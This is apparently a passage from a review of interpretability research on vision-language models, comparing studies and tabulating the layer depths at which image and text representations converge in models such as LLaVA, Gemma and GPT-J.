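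Shu and Li, in *Sparse Circuits of Vision Language Alignment*, used Joint Sparse Autoencoders, which describe image and text activations with a shared set of features. In LLaVA, they found pairs of image and text neurons for concepts such as food and animals, then intervened in both directions. Early circuits were needed to connect words to what the image shows, while later circuits were increasingly sufficient to steer the output. Their abstract gives no effect sizes.

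This pattern doesn't identify a point where image and text processing meet, because a model that handled only text could show it too. In any chain of steps, damage to an early step can remove information that every later step needs, and a change near the end can set the answer directly.

The other studies place the meeting point at different depths, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Model | What meets | Depth |
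|---|---|---|---|
| *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* | GPT-J with an image encoder | Image content and the words that neurons promote | Mostly layers 5 to 10 of 28 |
| *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* | LLaVA | Colour patches and colour words | Intermediate layers |
| Luo and colleagues | Idefics2 | Tasks from image and typed examples | From about halfway |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Features for appearance and word | From about layer 20 of 34 |
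| Xu and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5 | Neurons active for images and descriptions | Most common in late layers |
| *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* | Gemma | Image tokens and text SAE patterns | Later layers |
| *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | Image tokens and text SAE patterns | No natural match |

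In most of these results, image and text processing start out separate and become shared later, at depths ranging from a fifth of the way through the decoder to near its end. LLaMA-3.1 doesn't fit this pattern. The GPT-J neurons appear surprisingly early, given that the model's image encoder had never learned from text. Even within Gemma-3-4B, the depth depends on the concept. When the researchers showed it an image of a written sum, features for numerals appeared in the lower layers, and they suggest that simple content may converge earlier.

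Some sharing in the late layers is also unavoidable, because a model that answers in words has to represent its answer as a word by the last layer, even if it recognised the picture with circuits it never uses for text.
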